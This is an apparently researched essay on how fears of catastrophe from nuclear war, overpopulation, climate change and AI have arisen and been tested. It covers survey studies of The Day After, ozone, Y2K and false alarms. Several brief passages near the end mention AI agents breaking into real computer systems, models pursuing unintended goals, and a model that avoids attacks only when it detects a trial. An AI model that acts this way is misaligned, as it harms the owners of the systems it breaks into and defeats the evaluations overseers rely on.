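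Harper, who teaches environmental studies at Bates College in Maine, calls such episodes elite panics because prominent people create and spread them when they feel their position is under threat. His main objection is political. He thinks people who believe humanity is too violent and selfish to save itself will stop trying. But he says today's fears may have a basis, describes Cold War fears as grounded in real threats, and wants governments to take the risks of AI seriously. The essay doesn't support its headline's claim that these panics follow a schedule, since two panics a century apart don't establish one, and he himself mentions others in the early nineteenth century and the Cold War.

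Churchill's essay shows that a badly founded fear can still turn out to be true. He wondered whether a bomb the size of an orange might one day have the force of a thousand tons of cordite and destroy a township. He had very little evidence, because in 1924 physicists knew that atoms contained enormous energy but had no idea how to release it. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima 21 years later was far larger than an orange, at more than four tonnes, but it exploded with the force of about 15,000 tons of TNT.

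Beard and Bronson argue that modern risks differ from religious prophecy in two ways. Stories about the end of the world go back at least to the Mesopotamian flood, but in religious versions humanity always continues, whether on Earth, in an afterlife or through rebirth. Modern risks are "absolute", because there may be no reprieve and nothing afterwards. They are also "naturalistic", meaning people understand how they could happen within the laws of nature. Beard and Bronson add that the idea of human extinction may be fairly recent, because it depended partly on the discovery of fossils of extinct species.

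The difference in causes matters more, because other people can investigate a natural cause, unlike God's anger. They can measure how much soot a fire produces, for example. The absence of an afterlife makes extinction worse but no more likely. A warning that names a natural cause can still be wrong, as Ulrich's was about the German forests. Beard and Bronson also mention Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man* (1826), in which a plague kills nearly everyone by the end of the twenty-first century. A plague is a natural cause, but Shelley had no evidence that one was coming.

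## Did The Day After and films like it change what people thought or did?

About 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri, when ABC broadcast it on 20 November 1983. Campaigners still cite it when they hope that a new film about nuclear war or AI will change public policy. Surveys at the time suggest that the film and the publicity around it made people think more about nuclear war and feel worse about it, but hardly changed what they wanted the government to do. The claim that it changed President Reagan's policy is based mostly on timing.

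### The broadcast

*The Day After* follows a doctor in Kansas City, a farming family and an airman from a missile base while a crisis in Germany grows into a war. By the end, most of the main characters are dead or dying, and viewers never learn which side fired first. In *‘Remember! it's Only a Movie!’*, a history of how Americans received the film, Overpeck (2012) reports that the film-makers did without the Defense Department's help because the department insisted that the script blame the Soviet Union.

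ABC described The Day After as apolitical, but its director, Nicholas Meyer, told journalists that the network was spending millions "to go on the air and call Ronald Reagan a liar". Members of Reagan's administration had claimed that Americans could easily survive a nuclear war. One Defense Department official had said that everyone would survive if there were enough shovels to dig shelters.

The film's keenest supporters belonged to the nuclear freeze movement, which wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons. They obtained copies in advance, planned viewing parties for people new to the subject, and sent local groups discussion guides and advice on talking to reporters. One activist boasted that ABC was doing "a $7 million advertising job for our issue". Conservatives also expected the film to affect viewers. William Rusher, the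 publisher of National Review, predicted "ignorant public hysteria", and Reagan's communications director thought it would leave many people feeling hopeless.

Both sides overestimated how strongly viewers would react. Doctors cleared their schedules for the next day, but the helplines stayed mostly quiet. ABC followed the film with an interview in which the secretary of state, George Shultz, said that nuclear war was unacceptable and that American policy had been based on that view for decades. A panel that included Carl Sagan and Henry Kissinger then took questions from a studio audience, some of whom had taken notes during the film.

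### What the surveys found

Researchers knew weeks in advance that a huge audience would watch the film, so several teams had time to question people beforehand.

On the night of the broadcast, Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, telephoned random samples of Americans before and after the film. They found no real change in views about weapons or nuclear war. They also found no sign of a new mass movement in the number of people who contacted the White House, Congress, ABC, counselling services and anti-nuclear groups. The one surprise was a shift towards Reagan, which they compared to the way Americans rally behind a president in a crisis. Shultz's appearance may have contributed. A poll reported in *Time* and cited by Overpeck also found more support for Reagan's nuclear policies after the film, and fewer people who thought nuclear war likely.

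Surveys taken on the night of the broadcast can't detect opinions that take days to form. Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman (1985) interviewed the same people before and after the broadcast. Attitudes to defence and disarmament changed little, but nuclear war became a more important issue to many interviewees. News coverage and conversations about the film seemed to matter more than watching it.

*Fallout From The Day After* (Schofield and Pavelchak, 1989) reports the largest changes. Its survey questioned people two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. In the second round, people thought about nuclear war more, rated their chances of surviving one lower, and were less sure that they would want to survive. They also had less faith that they could help prevent a war. But more of them said they intended to take part in anti-nuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film.

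Schofield and Pavelchak call these reactions depressive, which is a reasonable description of people's loss of faith in their own actions. But the lower estimates of survival may have been more accurate, since officials had been telling the public that shelters made from doors and earth would protect them. The survey recorded what people intended to do, and many people who intend to join a campaign never do.

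Many of the changes occurred across the whole sample, including people who had not watched. Schofield and Pavelchak conclude that the controversy around the film contributed to its effect. World events may also have made people who were interviewed later more pessimistic about nuclear war. West Germany's parliament approved the deployment of new American missiles two days after the broadcast, and the next day Soviet negotiators walked out of talks on missiles in Europe.

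Steyaert (1985), in *When Imagination Defies Television*, expected the film to make people less willing to act, because it frightened them without showing them how to remove the danger. He and his colleagues gave questionnaires to 63 undergraduates before and after the film, and to 316 students who had not seen it. The viewers became more negative about nuclear weapons, so the prediction seems to have failed. The students who had not watched became more favourable to nuclear warfare. The researchers suggested that the publicity had made these students think about nuclear war too, but without the film's images. Most other studies of the film did not find the same result.

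### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies asked different questions. Crossen and colleagues asked mainly about policy, on which opinions did not change, while Schofield and Pavelchak asked mainly about feelings and expectations, which did. Schofield and Pavelchak make this point themselves, and complain that polls about government policy had given the impression that the film had no effect.

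Opinion about policy also had little room to change. By 1982 some polls already found that as many as eight in ten Americans supported a freeze, though about as many doubted that the Soviet Union would honour one. *The Day After* showed what a nuclear war would do to Kansas but gave viewers no reason to trust Soviet promises, so a viewer could become more frightened and still want more missiles. After the broadcast, the MacNeil/Lehrer NewsHour interviewed two politically active families on opposite sides of the dispute. Both took the film as an argument against deterrence, and neither changed its mind.

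Another difficulty is that viewers choose what to watch. Suppose 80% of the people who plan to watch a film about nuclear war support a freeze, compared with 70% of those who don't plan to watch it. Even if the film persuades nobody, a survey afterwards will find a ten-percentage-point gap between viewers and everyone else. Interviewing the same people before and after the film avoids this problem, but what they read in newspapers or hear from neighbours between the interviews could also change their views.

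Publicity before the broadcast makes the film's own effect even harder to isolate. Suppose the publicity raised everyone's concern by eight points and watching the film added two. Comparing viewers with non-viewers would show a difference of two points. Interviewing viewers before any publicity and again after the broadcast would show a rise of ten points, or six if half the publicity's effect had come before the first interview. All three figures would be correct, but they would measure different things. News magazines were covering the film by October, so even Schofield and Pavelchak's first interviews came after some of the publicity.

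Researchers can avoid most of these problems by deciding at random who watches. Kenneth Mulligan and Philip Habel (2011) did this with students and a feature film about abortion, and those who saw it became more supportive of legal abortion. Silvo Lenart and Kathleen McGraw (1989) studied *Amerika*, a 1987 ABC series about life under Soviet occupation, and found that watching it moved both liberals and conservatives in a conservative direction. Drama can therefore change political opinions, at least for a while. But students who watch a film for an experiment don't argue about it with their families or hear a secretary of state explain it afterwards, so the effect on people watching at home may be different.

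None of the main surveys shows whether the changes lasted. Six months later, the New York Times talked to some high-school students about the film. One said that nuclear weapons would affect how she voted that autumn and thought the film was part of the reason. Another said that he and his friends had quickly tired of the subject. In November 1984 Reagan won 49 of the 50 states against Walter Mondale, who supported a freeze. Voters had many other reasons to choose Reagan, chiefly the economy, but the result is hard to reconcile with a lasting change in public opinion.

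### Did the film change Reagan's policy?

Reagan watched a tape of *The Day After* at Camp David on 10 October 1983, six weeks before the public saw it. He wrote in his diary that it was very effective and had left him "greatly depressed". He concluded that the country had to do all it could to have a deterrent and to see that there was never a nuclear war. On 18 November, after a briefing on American war plans that he found sobering, he wrote that the film was anti-nuclear propaganda but that the administration would use it to show why its policy was right.

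On 16 January 1984, Reagan gave a conciliatory speech about the Soviet Union, in which he imagined an ordinary Russian couple meeting an American one and finding how much they had in common. The political scientist Beth Fischer argued in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997) that his policy changed in the months before this speech. She thinks the film, the briefing on war plans and the Soviet reaction to the Able Archer exercise all contributed. David Craig, who wrote *Apocalypse Television*, went further, telling GBH, a Boston broadcaster, that according to historians the film "led to a whole reversal in his rhetoric, his tone, his policy".

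Overpeck finds no immediately noticeable effect on foreign policy. Reagan went ahead with the new missiles in Europe because he thought they would push the Soviet Union back to the negotiating table. He also wanted faster research on the Strategic Defense Initiative, his plan for a shield against nuclear missiles, announced seven months before he saw the film. The freeze movement opposed both the new missiles and the shield.

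Reagan also disliked nuclear weapons before the film came out. In an April 1982 radio address, he said that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. In February 1983 he met the Soviet ambassador privately to look for ways to improve relations. The historian Paul Lettow, in *Ronald Reagan and His Quest to Abolish Nuclear Weapons* (2005), traces Reagan's wish to abolish them to long before his presidency. Craig told GBH that Reagan had already disagreed with his military about whether a nuclear war was winnable, which makes the claim of "a whole reversal" hard to defend.

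Arms talks did not resume until March 1985, the month Mikhail Gorbachev came to power, and the treaty abolishing US and Soviet medium-range missiles followed in December 1987. Just Security's *Could “A House of Dynamite” Spark a Public Rethink of Nuclear Risk?* (2025) credits *The Day After* with "real political consequences" because Reagan went on to negotiate treaties, but it leaves out the change of Soviet leader and the four years between the film and the 1987 treaty. Meyer has denied the popular story that Reagan sent him a telegram thanking the film for its part in the treaty.

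The diary does show that the film upset a president, which few campaigners can claim to have done. It may have made him think more often about a danger he already took seriously. But he saw it within a few months of the Korean airliner's destruction, the war-plan briefing and Able Archer, and with an election a year away. Nobody can tell from the timing how much each contributed. His first response was to defend his existing policies, as many other viewers defended their existing views.

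### Other nuclear films

In 1965 the BBC made *The War Game*, Peter Watkins's drama about a nuclear attack on Kent, but refused to broadcast it for 20 years because it thought the film too horrifying for television. Peace groups showed it in cinemas and halls, often to audiences who already agreed with them. *Threads*, which the BBC broadcast in September 1984, follows an attack on Sheffield and the nuclear winter after it, and ends more than a decade later among starving survivors. Many Britons still remember how badly it frightened them, but those memories do not show that it changed anyone's opinion or led anyone to join a campaign. Overpeck points out that most scholarship on nuclear films interprets the films' meaning and largely assumes that audiences understood them in the same way.

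The evidence is better for Christopher Nolan's *Oppenheimer* (2023), about the physicist who led the building of the first atomic bombs. Researchers polled about 1,000 Italians before the film opened and a similar number afterwards, of whom 214 had seen it. They compared these viewers with people who had no plans to see the film and with people who planned to but hadn't yet. The second group probably resembled the viewers more closely, because its members had also chosen to see the film.

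Watching *Oppenheimer* did not make Italians more likely to want American nuclear weapons out of their country, or less likely to accept the use or spread of nuclear weapons. Support for arms control negotiations may have risen, but this result depended on the method of analysis. The film is mostly about one man's career and deals little with present policy, so it is a weaker test of the effect of frightening films than *The Day After* was.

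Kathryn Bigelow's *A House of Dynamite* (2025) is closer in subject. American officials have minutes to respond to a missile heading for Chicago, and the film ends before anyone sees the missile land. *Risky Business*, published by NTI, a group that campaigns to reduce nuclear dangers, expresses hope that the film will reach young adults who watch streaming services but do not follow the news. It was the most-streamed film on Netflix in the week when PBS News Hour interviewed its writer for *'A House of Dynamite' sparks nuclear threat discussion*.

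No known survey compares the opinions of the film's viewers before and after they saw it. According to Just Security, web searches about nuclear weapons rose in the film's first week on Netflix and then quickly fell. The American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites a few months earlier had prompted more searches. Searches for the system meant to shoot down incoming missiles reached their highest level in at least five years, perhaps because that system fails in the film. Some viewers may have concluded, as Reagan did, that the country needed better missile defences, but searches cannot show how many.

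### Climate films and gloomy messages

In the Hollywood film *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), global warming disrupts Atlantic currents and much of the northern hemisphere freezes within days. Climate scientists said such a rapid freeze was impossible. Anthony Leiserowitz (2004) surveyed Americans after the film's release and found that 83% of those who had seen it were somewhat or very concerned about global warming, compared with 72% of those who had not. Viewers also said they were more willing to act.

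Some of that gap probably existed before anyone saw the film. Only about one American adult in ten had seen it, so even if it caused the whole 11-point difference, it raised national concern by only about one point. *The Day After* reached more than half of American adults in a single evening, which no cinema release can do.

Thomas Lowe and colleagues (2006) questioned British cinema-goers before and after they saw the same film. Afterwards, viewers were more concerned about climate change and other environmental risks, and many said they wanted to act but did not know what they could do. But they were also less likely to believe that climate change would cause extreme events. They had trouble telling which parts of the film were science, and the exaggerated scenes may have weakened the film as a warning by making the real forecasts look like fiction too.

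A much larger experiment tested messages rather than films. Madalina Vlasceanu, Kimberly Doell and colleagues (2024) recruited 59,440 people in 63 countries and randomly gave each person one of 11 exercises or messages about climate change, or none. One message described frightening consequences of warming to provoke negative emotions. It increased people's willingness to share climate information on social media by about 12%, more than any of the others.

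The researchers also gave participants a tedious task, searching pages of numbers for particular combinations, and paid for trees to be planted for each page they completed. None of the 11 treatments made people do more of this work, and several made them do less. Sharing a post takes only a few seconds, so campaigners who judge a gloomy message by how widely people share it are likely to overestimate how much people will do because of it.

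Frightening messages do persuade people in some settings. Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015) combined 248 samples, mostly from health research, and found that such messages had a modest effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour. On average, a person who received one was more persuaded than about 61% of people who did not. The messages worked better when they told people what to do and that they could do it, and when the action was needed only once, such as getting vaccinated.

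People can protect themselves from some diseases by getting vaccinated, but they cannot prevent a nuclear war on their own. This may be why Schofield and Pavelchak found people more willing to campaign but less confident that campaigning would help. Frightening messages about AI have the same problem, since most readers do not build AI systems or write the laws that govern them.

### Extinction headlines and *The AI Doc*

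Some critics argue that warnings of human extinction from AI distract people from harm that AI already does, such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Each group read five headlines and opening paragraphs about AI's threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits, except for a control group, which read none.

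The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Concern about present harms stayed higher than concern about extinction in every group. In the first experiment, reading about extinction also raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause present harms.

The paper's title slightly overstates its results. In the second experiment, people who read the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The third and largest experiment did not replicate this result. The experiments are good evidence against a large distraction effect on individual readers immediately after they read a few headlines, but they do not rule out a small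 one.

They also can't show whether extinction warnings affect what governments fund or regulate. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI systems as if they were people, makes this point and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can hide documented harms. A minister has a limited budget and staff, so attention to one danger can reduce attention to another even if voters worry about both.

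Some campaigners have the opposite worry, that extinction warnings do too little. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that such warnings have not produced sustained public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and cannot connect the danger with their own lives. They tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that jobs, relationships and mental health are better subjects. Some of the researchers work for campaign groups, so their advice is also campaign strategy. Their results fit Hoes and Gilardi's finding that present harms worry people more than extinction does. The advice would help someone whose main concern is extinction only if people who become worried about jobs also come to support measures against losing control of AI.

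A live argument can change minds more than headlines do. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people before and after a Harvard event in March 2026. At the event, Nate Soares argued that AI could cause human extinction, and Kestin put questions and counterarguments to him. Participants estimated the chance that AI would kill or permanently disempower humanity if companies developed it largely unimpeded. Among the 89 who answered both times, the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

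That rise looks larger than it was because participants chose from seven ranges, so the median moved by only one step. The average rose from about 51% to 57%. Of the 89 participants, 54 gave the same answer before and after, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. Answers changed most among the 15 people who knew little about the subject, 9 of whom raised their estimates. Chance is unlikely to explain why so many more people moved up than down. But the participants had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the speaker was one of the two people who wrote up the results. Participants also answered again as soon as the talk ended, and nobody has reported what they thought a month later.

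The closest equivalent to *The Day After* for AI is a documentary, *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, which opened in American cinemas on 27 March 2026. It follows its co-director, Daniel Roher, who was about to become a father, as he asks experts and the heads of AI companies what to expect. More than 40 people gave interviews, some much more hopeful than others, so the film is less focused on a single message than ABC's was. One interviewee, Tristan Harris of the campaign group Center for Humane Technology, has cited *The Day After* as an inspiration, according to Netflix Junkie's *The Next ‘Social Dilemma’?* (2026).

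Center for Humane Technology also uses methods similar to those of the freeze groups in 1983. Its web page for the film, *The AI Doc*, offers viewers a discussion guide and invites them to join a movement. The film reached Netflix in September, and the group's *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026) announced that hundreds of millions of people could now see it. That is the number of people with access, which is far larger than the number who will watch. As with *A House of Dynamite*, no study of the film's effect on viewers' opinions has come to light. Any such study would now have to separate the film's effect from that of a year of news about AI systems breaking into other companies' computers and researchers resigning in alarm.

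Harris told the Associated Press that he hoped the AI documentary would be like *An Inconvenient Truth*, Al Gore's 2006 film about global warming (WTOP News, *A group of Oscar winners set out to make the definitive AI documentary*, 2026). The evidence about Gore's film is unusually good because the economist Grant Jacobsen (2011) looked at what people bought instead of asking what they thought. He compared purchases of carbon offsets, which are voluntary payments to cancel out one's own emissions, in areas near cinemas that showed the film and areas farther away. In the two months after the film's release, purchases near the cinemas rose by 50% relative to purchases farther away. He found little evidence that the people who bought offsets because of the film bought them again a year later.

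## Did some disasters fail to happen because the warnings were heeded?

Frightening films seem to have done little to change policy, but governments have sometimes acted on warnings from scientists and engineers. A warning that proves false because people acted on it is a self-defeating prophecy.

Anyone whose forecast of disaster fails can claim that the warning prevented it. People in many countries have beaten drums during an eclipse to bring back the sun, which would have returned anyway. To credit a warning with preventing a disaster, a historian needs a known cause, an action that removed it, and a credible account of what would have happened otherwise.

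### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland asked what became of the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) that escaped from spray cans and refrigerators. Almost nothing in the lower air breaks these gases down. Molina and Rowland calculated that CFCs would drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would split off chlorine atoms. Each chlorine atom would then destroy ozone in two steps:

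Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom is free again at the end, so it can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. In 1979 the National Academy of Sciences estimated that CFCs would eventually destroy about 16% of the world's ozone, but by 1984 it had lowered the figure to 2–4%. A sceptic could reasonably have called the warning exaggerated.

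In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over their Antarctic station was thinning sharply every spring. Ozone is measured in Dobson units, and 100 units would form a layer one millimetre thick at ground-level pressure. According to NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum*, no reading below 220 had been seen before 1979. The lowest reading was 194 that year, 124 in 1985 and 73 in 1994. Molina and Rowland had identified the right cause, but the models left out reactions on the icy clouds of the polar winter and so failed to predict where the damage would be worst.

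Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, while research aircraft were still collecting the measurements that tied the ozone hole to chlorine. The original treaty only halved CFC production, and under it chlorine would have kept rising for decades. Later amendments ended production almost completely. Since about 2000, ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica have fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the hole, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. Monitoring stations can also detect violations, as they did when factories in eastern China began making a banned CFC again after 2012.

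Paul Newman of NASA and his colleagues simulated a world without the Montreal Protocol, in which CFC production kept growing by 3% a year. In their 2009 study, that world lost 17% of its ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065, when the summer sun in Washington would burn skin in about five minutes. The 2065 figure is best treated as an upper limit, because 3% annual growth from 1987 would have multiplied production by ten, and governments would probably have acted once skin cancer rose. The 2020 figure is more plausible because it assumes far fewer years of unchecked growth.

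Estimates of the harm avoided vary even more. Slides from CHE (2013), a network concerned with health and the environment, cite a UN figure of 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts. A 2021 American study estimated that more than 400 million skin cancers, most of them not fatal, would be avoided in the United States alone. Its figure is higher because it counted everyone born up to 2100.

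The size of the ozone hole in a single year is poor evidence of whether the ozone layer is recovering. The 2025 hole was the fifth smallest since 1992 (IT-Online's *2025 ozone hole ranks as 5th-smallest since 1992* (2025)). On 16 September 2026 the head of the World Meteorological Organization called the recovery a success story (Wang's *世界气象组织：全球臭氧层恢复持续见效* (2026), for the Chinese news agency Xinhua). Two days later the new hole reached about 27 million square kilometres, the seventh largest in 48 years. Unusually strong winds around Antarctica had kept the air cold. Newman estimated that the hole could have been 2.6 to 5.2 million square kilometres larger with chlorine at its 2000 level (The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026)). Chlorine measurements and the hole's later formation in the season are better evidence of recovery.

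The last full official assessment, in 2022, projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2066 over the Antarctic, by 2045 over the Arctic and by 2040 elsewhere. The next full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

Ozone is a clear case of a disaster that people prevented, though humanity was not extinct even in the simulated world of 2065. However, many manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, which do not deplete the ozone layer but can trap thousands of times as much heat as carbon dioxide. Governments agreed in 2016 to reduce those too.

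### Acid rain

Burning coal releases sulphur dioxide, which turns to sulphuric acid in the air and falls with rain and snow. American power stations emitted nearly 16 million tons of sulphur dioxide in 1990, when Congress passed a law to limit the total. By 2020 they emitted about a twentieth as much. The cause of acid rain and the action taken against it are clear, but people still argue about how much damage the law prevented.

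A 1996 federal review found no known harm from acid rain to most American forests, but it found damage to sensitive ones, especially high spruce and fir forests in the east, and warned that the damage might spread. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a 2013 study by Hansen and Tickner for the European Environment Agency, cites this review against critics who claimed that acid rain posed little or no threat to American forests, crops or lakes. The findings support a narrower warning than the one Ulrich gave about German forests. The law's largest benefit was probably fewer deaths from breathing fine sulphate particles, a benefit that had little to do with the original fear of dying lakes and trees.

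### The Y2K fault

Many twentieth-century computer programs stored years as two digits, so 2000 would look like 1900. Engineers warned that computers would miscalculate ages, debts and expiry dates, and some commentators expected power cuts and crashing aircraft. Governments and companies spent an estimated $300 billion or more on repairs, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000.

The Y2K bug caused real failures. In the last days of 1999, thousands of card readers in British shops stopped working because they checked dates a few days ahead, which fell in 2000. A hospital computer in Sheffield gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

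But countries that spent little on repairs, such as Italy, also had few failures, as the economist John Quiggin objected in 2005. About 1.5 million small American businesses had reportedly made no repairs, yet on the first working day of 2000 the government's Small Business Administration took only about 40 calls about computer problems, roughly the usual number.

Defenders of the repairs reply that small firms mostly used standard software, which its makers had already fixed, and that countries with small budgets depended less on old, custom-built systems. Both points are fair and explain why those users were safe, but they don't show that everyone else needed to spend so much. Many faults, such as a wrong date on a shop's invoice, could have been fixed cheaply after they appeared, though a bank that loses track of a million accounts may not be able to wait for a repair. The repairs probably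 prevented serious trouble at banks, telephone companies and government offices, but nobody has given a credible account of how the fault would have brought down civilisation.

### Harvests, treaties and emissions

Will Petillo argues in *Memetic Judo #1*, a list of replies to people who dismiss those worried about AI as doomsday prophets, that expert warnings have a fairly good record. He counts ozone loss and nuclear war as real dangers averted by cooperation, and climate change as one that is probably mostly averted. He admits he was working from memory, and so far only the ozone example passes the test of a disaster averted because people heeded the warnings.

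Petillo calls the population warning false. The effort to grow more food began before Ehrlich published *The Population Bomb* in 1968, which weakens any defence that his warning frightened governments into it. The Rockefeller Foundation began its crop programme in Mexico in 1943, Borlaug joined it the next year, and India was importing his wheat seed by the thousands of tonnes in 1966. Earlier warnings are more likely to have had that effect. Beard and Bronson mention two 1948 books, by William Vogt and Fairfield Osborn, that linked soil erosion and other environmental damage to the collapse of civilisation. The historian John Perkins has argued that American officials and foundations paid for crop research in the following years partly because they feared hungry countries would turn communist. Fear of overpopulation probably did help to raise harvests, but Ehrlich himself had written that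 no emergency programme could prevent the famines.

Beard and Bronson credit policy with slowing the spread of nuclear weapons because far fewer states built them than Kennedy feared. That comparison doesn't show how many would have built them without those policies. Most countries that signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 had little wish for a bomb, so their restraint is weak evidence that the treaty worked. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in 2016 and still found that members were less likely to seek nuclear weapons. The cases of South Korea and Taiwan are more convincing, since both gave up weapons programmes under heavy American pressure. Together, the treaty and American pressure probably kept the number of nuclear states down by a few, but not by as many as 15.

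It is much harder to say that anyone averted nuclear war. The weapons still exist, and nobody can separate the effects of treaties from those of deterrence and luck.

Hausfather and colleagues attribute a fall of about 0.7°C in expected warming to policy and technology together. The two are hard to separate because subsidies in Germany, China and elsewhere created the market in which solar panels became cheap. Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik estimated in 2018 that such policies accounted for about 60% of the fall in the cost of solar panels between 1980 and 2012. But American power companies also burned less coal because fracking, which had little to do with climate warnings, had made gas cheap.

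Most of the 0.7°C also lies in the future, so climate warnings have so far changed the forecast much more than the actual temperature. Shaikh Eskander and Sam Fankhauser calculated in 2020 that climate laws had prevented 38 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions between 1999 and 2016, about one year's worth. If five years of emissions add 0.1°C, as UNEP estimates, those laws had prevented about 0.02°C of warming by 2016.

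### The cost of heeding a false alarm

Under the precautionary principle, governments may act against a suspected danger before scientists have proved it. Critics say this leads to rules against dangers that do not exist and deprives people of the benefits of whatever the rules forbid. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein adds that bans carry risks of their own, so a strict version would forbid both acting and doing nothing.

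Hansen and Tickner collected 88 alleged false alarms, mostly from a few books by critics of regulation, and looked up what scientific panels had since concluded. They counted a case as a real false alarm only if regulators had acted to reduce a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", defined as 67–95%, that the risk did not exist.

| How Hansen and Tickner classed the case | Number | Example |
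|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Ozone loss, acid rain, global warming |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Regulators took no action | 11 | The claim that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine causes autism |
| Critics had considered only some of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing one risk would have created another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Swine flu |

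The other three genuine false alarms were a 1977 American decision to label the sweetener saccharin as a cancer risk, long delays in approving irradiated food, and extra maize planted in 1971 to offset losses from a crop disease that did much less damage than expected. Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is "misplaced".

The swine flu case shows the harm a mistake can do. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a flu virus similar to the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919, and one of them died. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people had received the vaccine when officials stopped the programme because of reports linking the vaccine to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By mid-December they knew of 107 cases and six deaths. The epidemic never came. One adviser had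 suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer, but the committee never properly discussed the idea.

The vaccination programme and the lawsuits cost about $224 million. The 1968 flu pandemic had cost the United States $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented half of such a loss, the programme was worth the money as long as the chance of a pandemic was above about 11%. Ford's decision in March 1976 was therefore more defensible than it looked by the end of the year, although storing the vaccine might have been better.

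The figure of four false alarms in 88 cases makes them look rarer than the evidence allows, because the 88 include open cases in which nobody has shown that the danger was real. Hansen and Tickner treat 32 cases as settled, 28 as real risks and four as false alarms, which is a false alarm rate of one in eight. If every open case proved harmless, and regulators had acted on all of them, the total would be 36 out of 88, or 41%. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, thought the idea behind an earlier version of the study was excellent, but objected that it had used questionable criteria to label many highly uncertain risks as "real".

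The definition also leaves out harm that alarms cause without leading to regulation. Fewer British parents had their children vaccinated after the MMR scare, though health officials kept recommending the vaccine. Hansen and Tickner looked only for cases in health and the environment, so their list omits forced sterilisation, which did far more harm than any of their four false alarms. It also omits Y2K, which the agency had named as a possible case for study after its first report, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*.

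### What a claim about AI would need

If governments adopt the limits that Amodei and others have proposed, and ten years pass without a catastrophe, some people will say the warnings saved the world and others will say the warnings were false.

A claim about local harm could pass the test. If a company finds a model attacking outside computers, and the attacks stop after it changes the model's training, it can run both versions through the same sealed trials and count the attacks. Outsiders would need to repeat the trials and rule out that the new version avoids attacks only when it detects a trial.

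A claim to have averted extinction would need much more evidence. Chemists couldn't test the ozone warning on a second Earth either, but they could measure each reaction in a laboratory, and their models could reproduce the real ozone hole before anyone used them to simulate a world without the treaty. Nobody has a comparable model of how people would lose control of AI. To claim credit later, campaigners would have to state now which measurable property makes AI systems dangerous and at what level, then show that limits on AI kept it below that level.

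They would also have to account for any equivalent of Italy in 2000. If developers outside an agreement built equally capable systems without the safeguards, and those systems did no great harm for years, it would be hard to argue that the safeguards had saved everyone else. If every country obeyed a ban on such systems, there would be no comparison to make, so nobody could show from the result whether the ban had been necessary.

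## What evidence stands behind each of the four warnings?

Of the four warnings, the one about AI has the widest gap between what people have observed and what they fear. Experiments and accidents since 2025 show that AI systems sometimes do harmful things nobody asked for, but there is no tested model of how this behavior would lead to human extinction.

| | Nuclear war | Overpopulation | Global warming | AI |
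|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the harmful mechanism work? | Yes for destroying cities, uncertain for nuclear winter | Food shortage can kill, but the link from population growth to mass famine failed | Yes, carbon dioxide traps heat | Partly: models do pursue unintended goals, but only on a small scale |
| Do people measure the driving trend? | Yes for weapons, no for the risk of war | Yes | Yes | Yes for capabilities, hardly at all for goals |
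| Has a model passed a test against outcomes? | No for the chance of war, partly for soot | No for famine, too early to say for World3 | Yes for temperature, no for social collapse | No |
| Have smaller instances occurred? | Two bombed cities and several false alarms | Famines, but mostly from poverty, war and bad policy | Over 1°C of warming, with worse heatwaves | Agents broke into real computer systems in 2026 |
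| Do experts agree? | Mostly on what a large war would do, not on how likely it is | Not even in 1968 | Yes on cause and rough size, no on collapse | No |
| How much depends on human response? | Almost everything | A great deal | Most of the future warming, and much of the harm | Almost everything, until people lose control |

The uncertain parts of the nuclear warning are the chance of a war and the amount of soot it would produce. Without a severe nuclear winter, it is hard to explain how a war could kill everyone. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), an American group that studies how well people predict, found that disagreement about nuclear winter was a major reason forecasters gave different odds of extinction. Forecasters also disagreed about how often nuclear catastrophes had happened. Some counted Hiroshima and Nagasaki as one or two events in 77 years, while others counted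 none. One team noted that such choices could change the estimate by a factor of ten or more.

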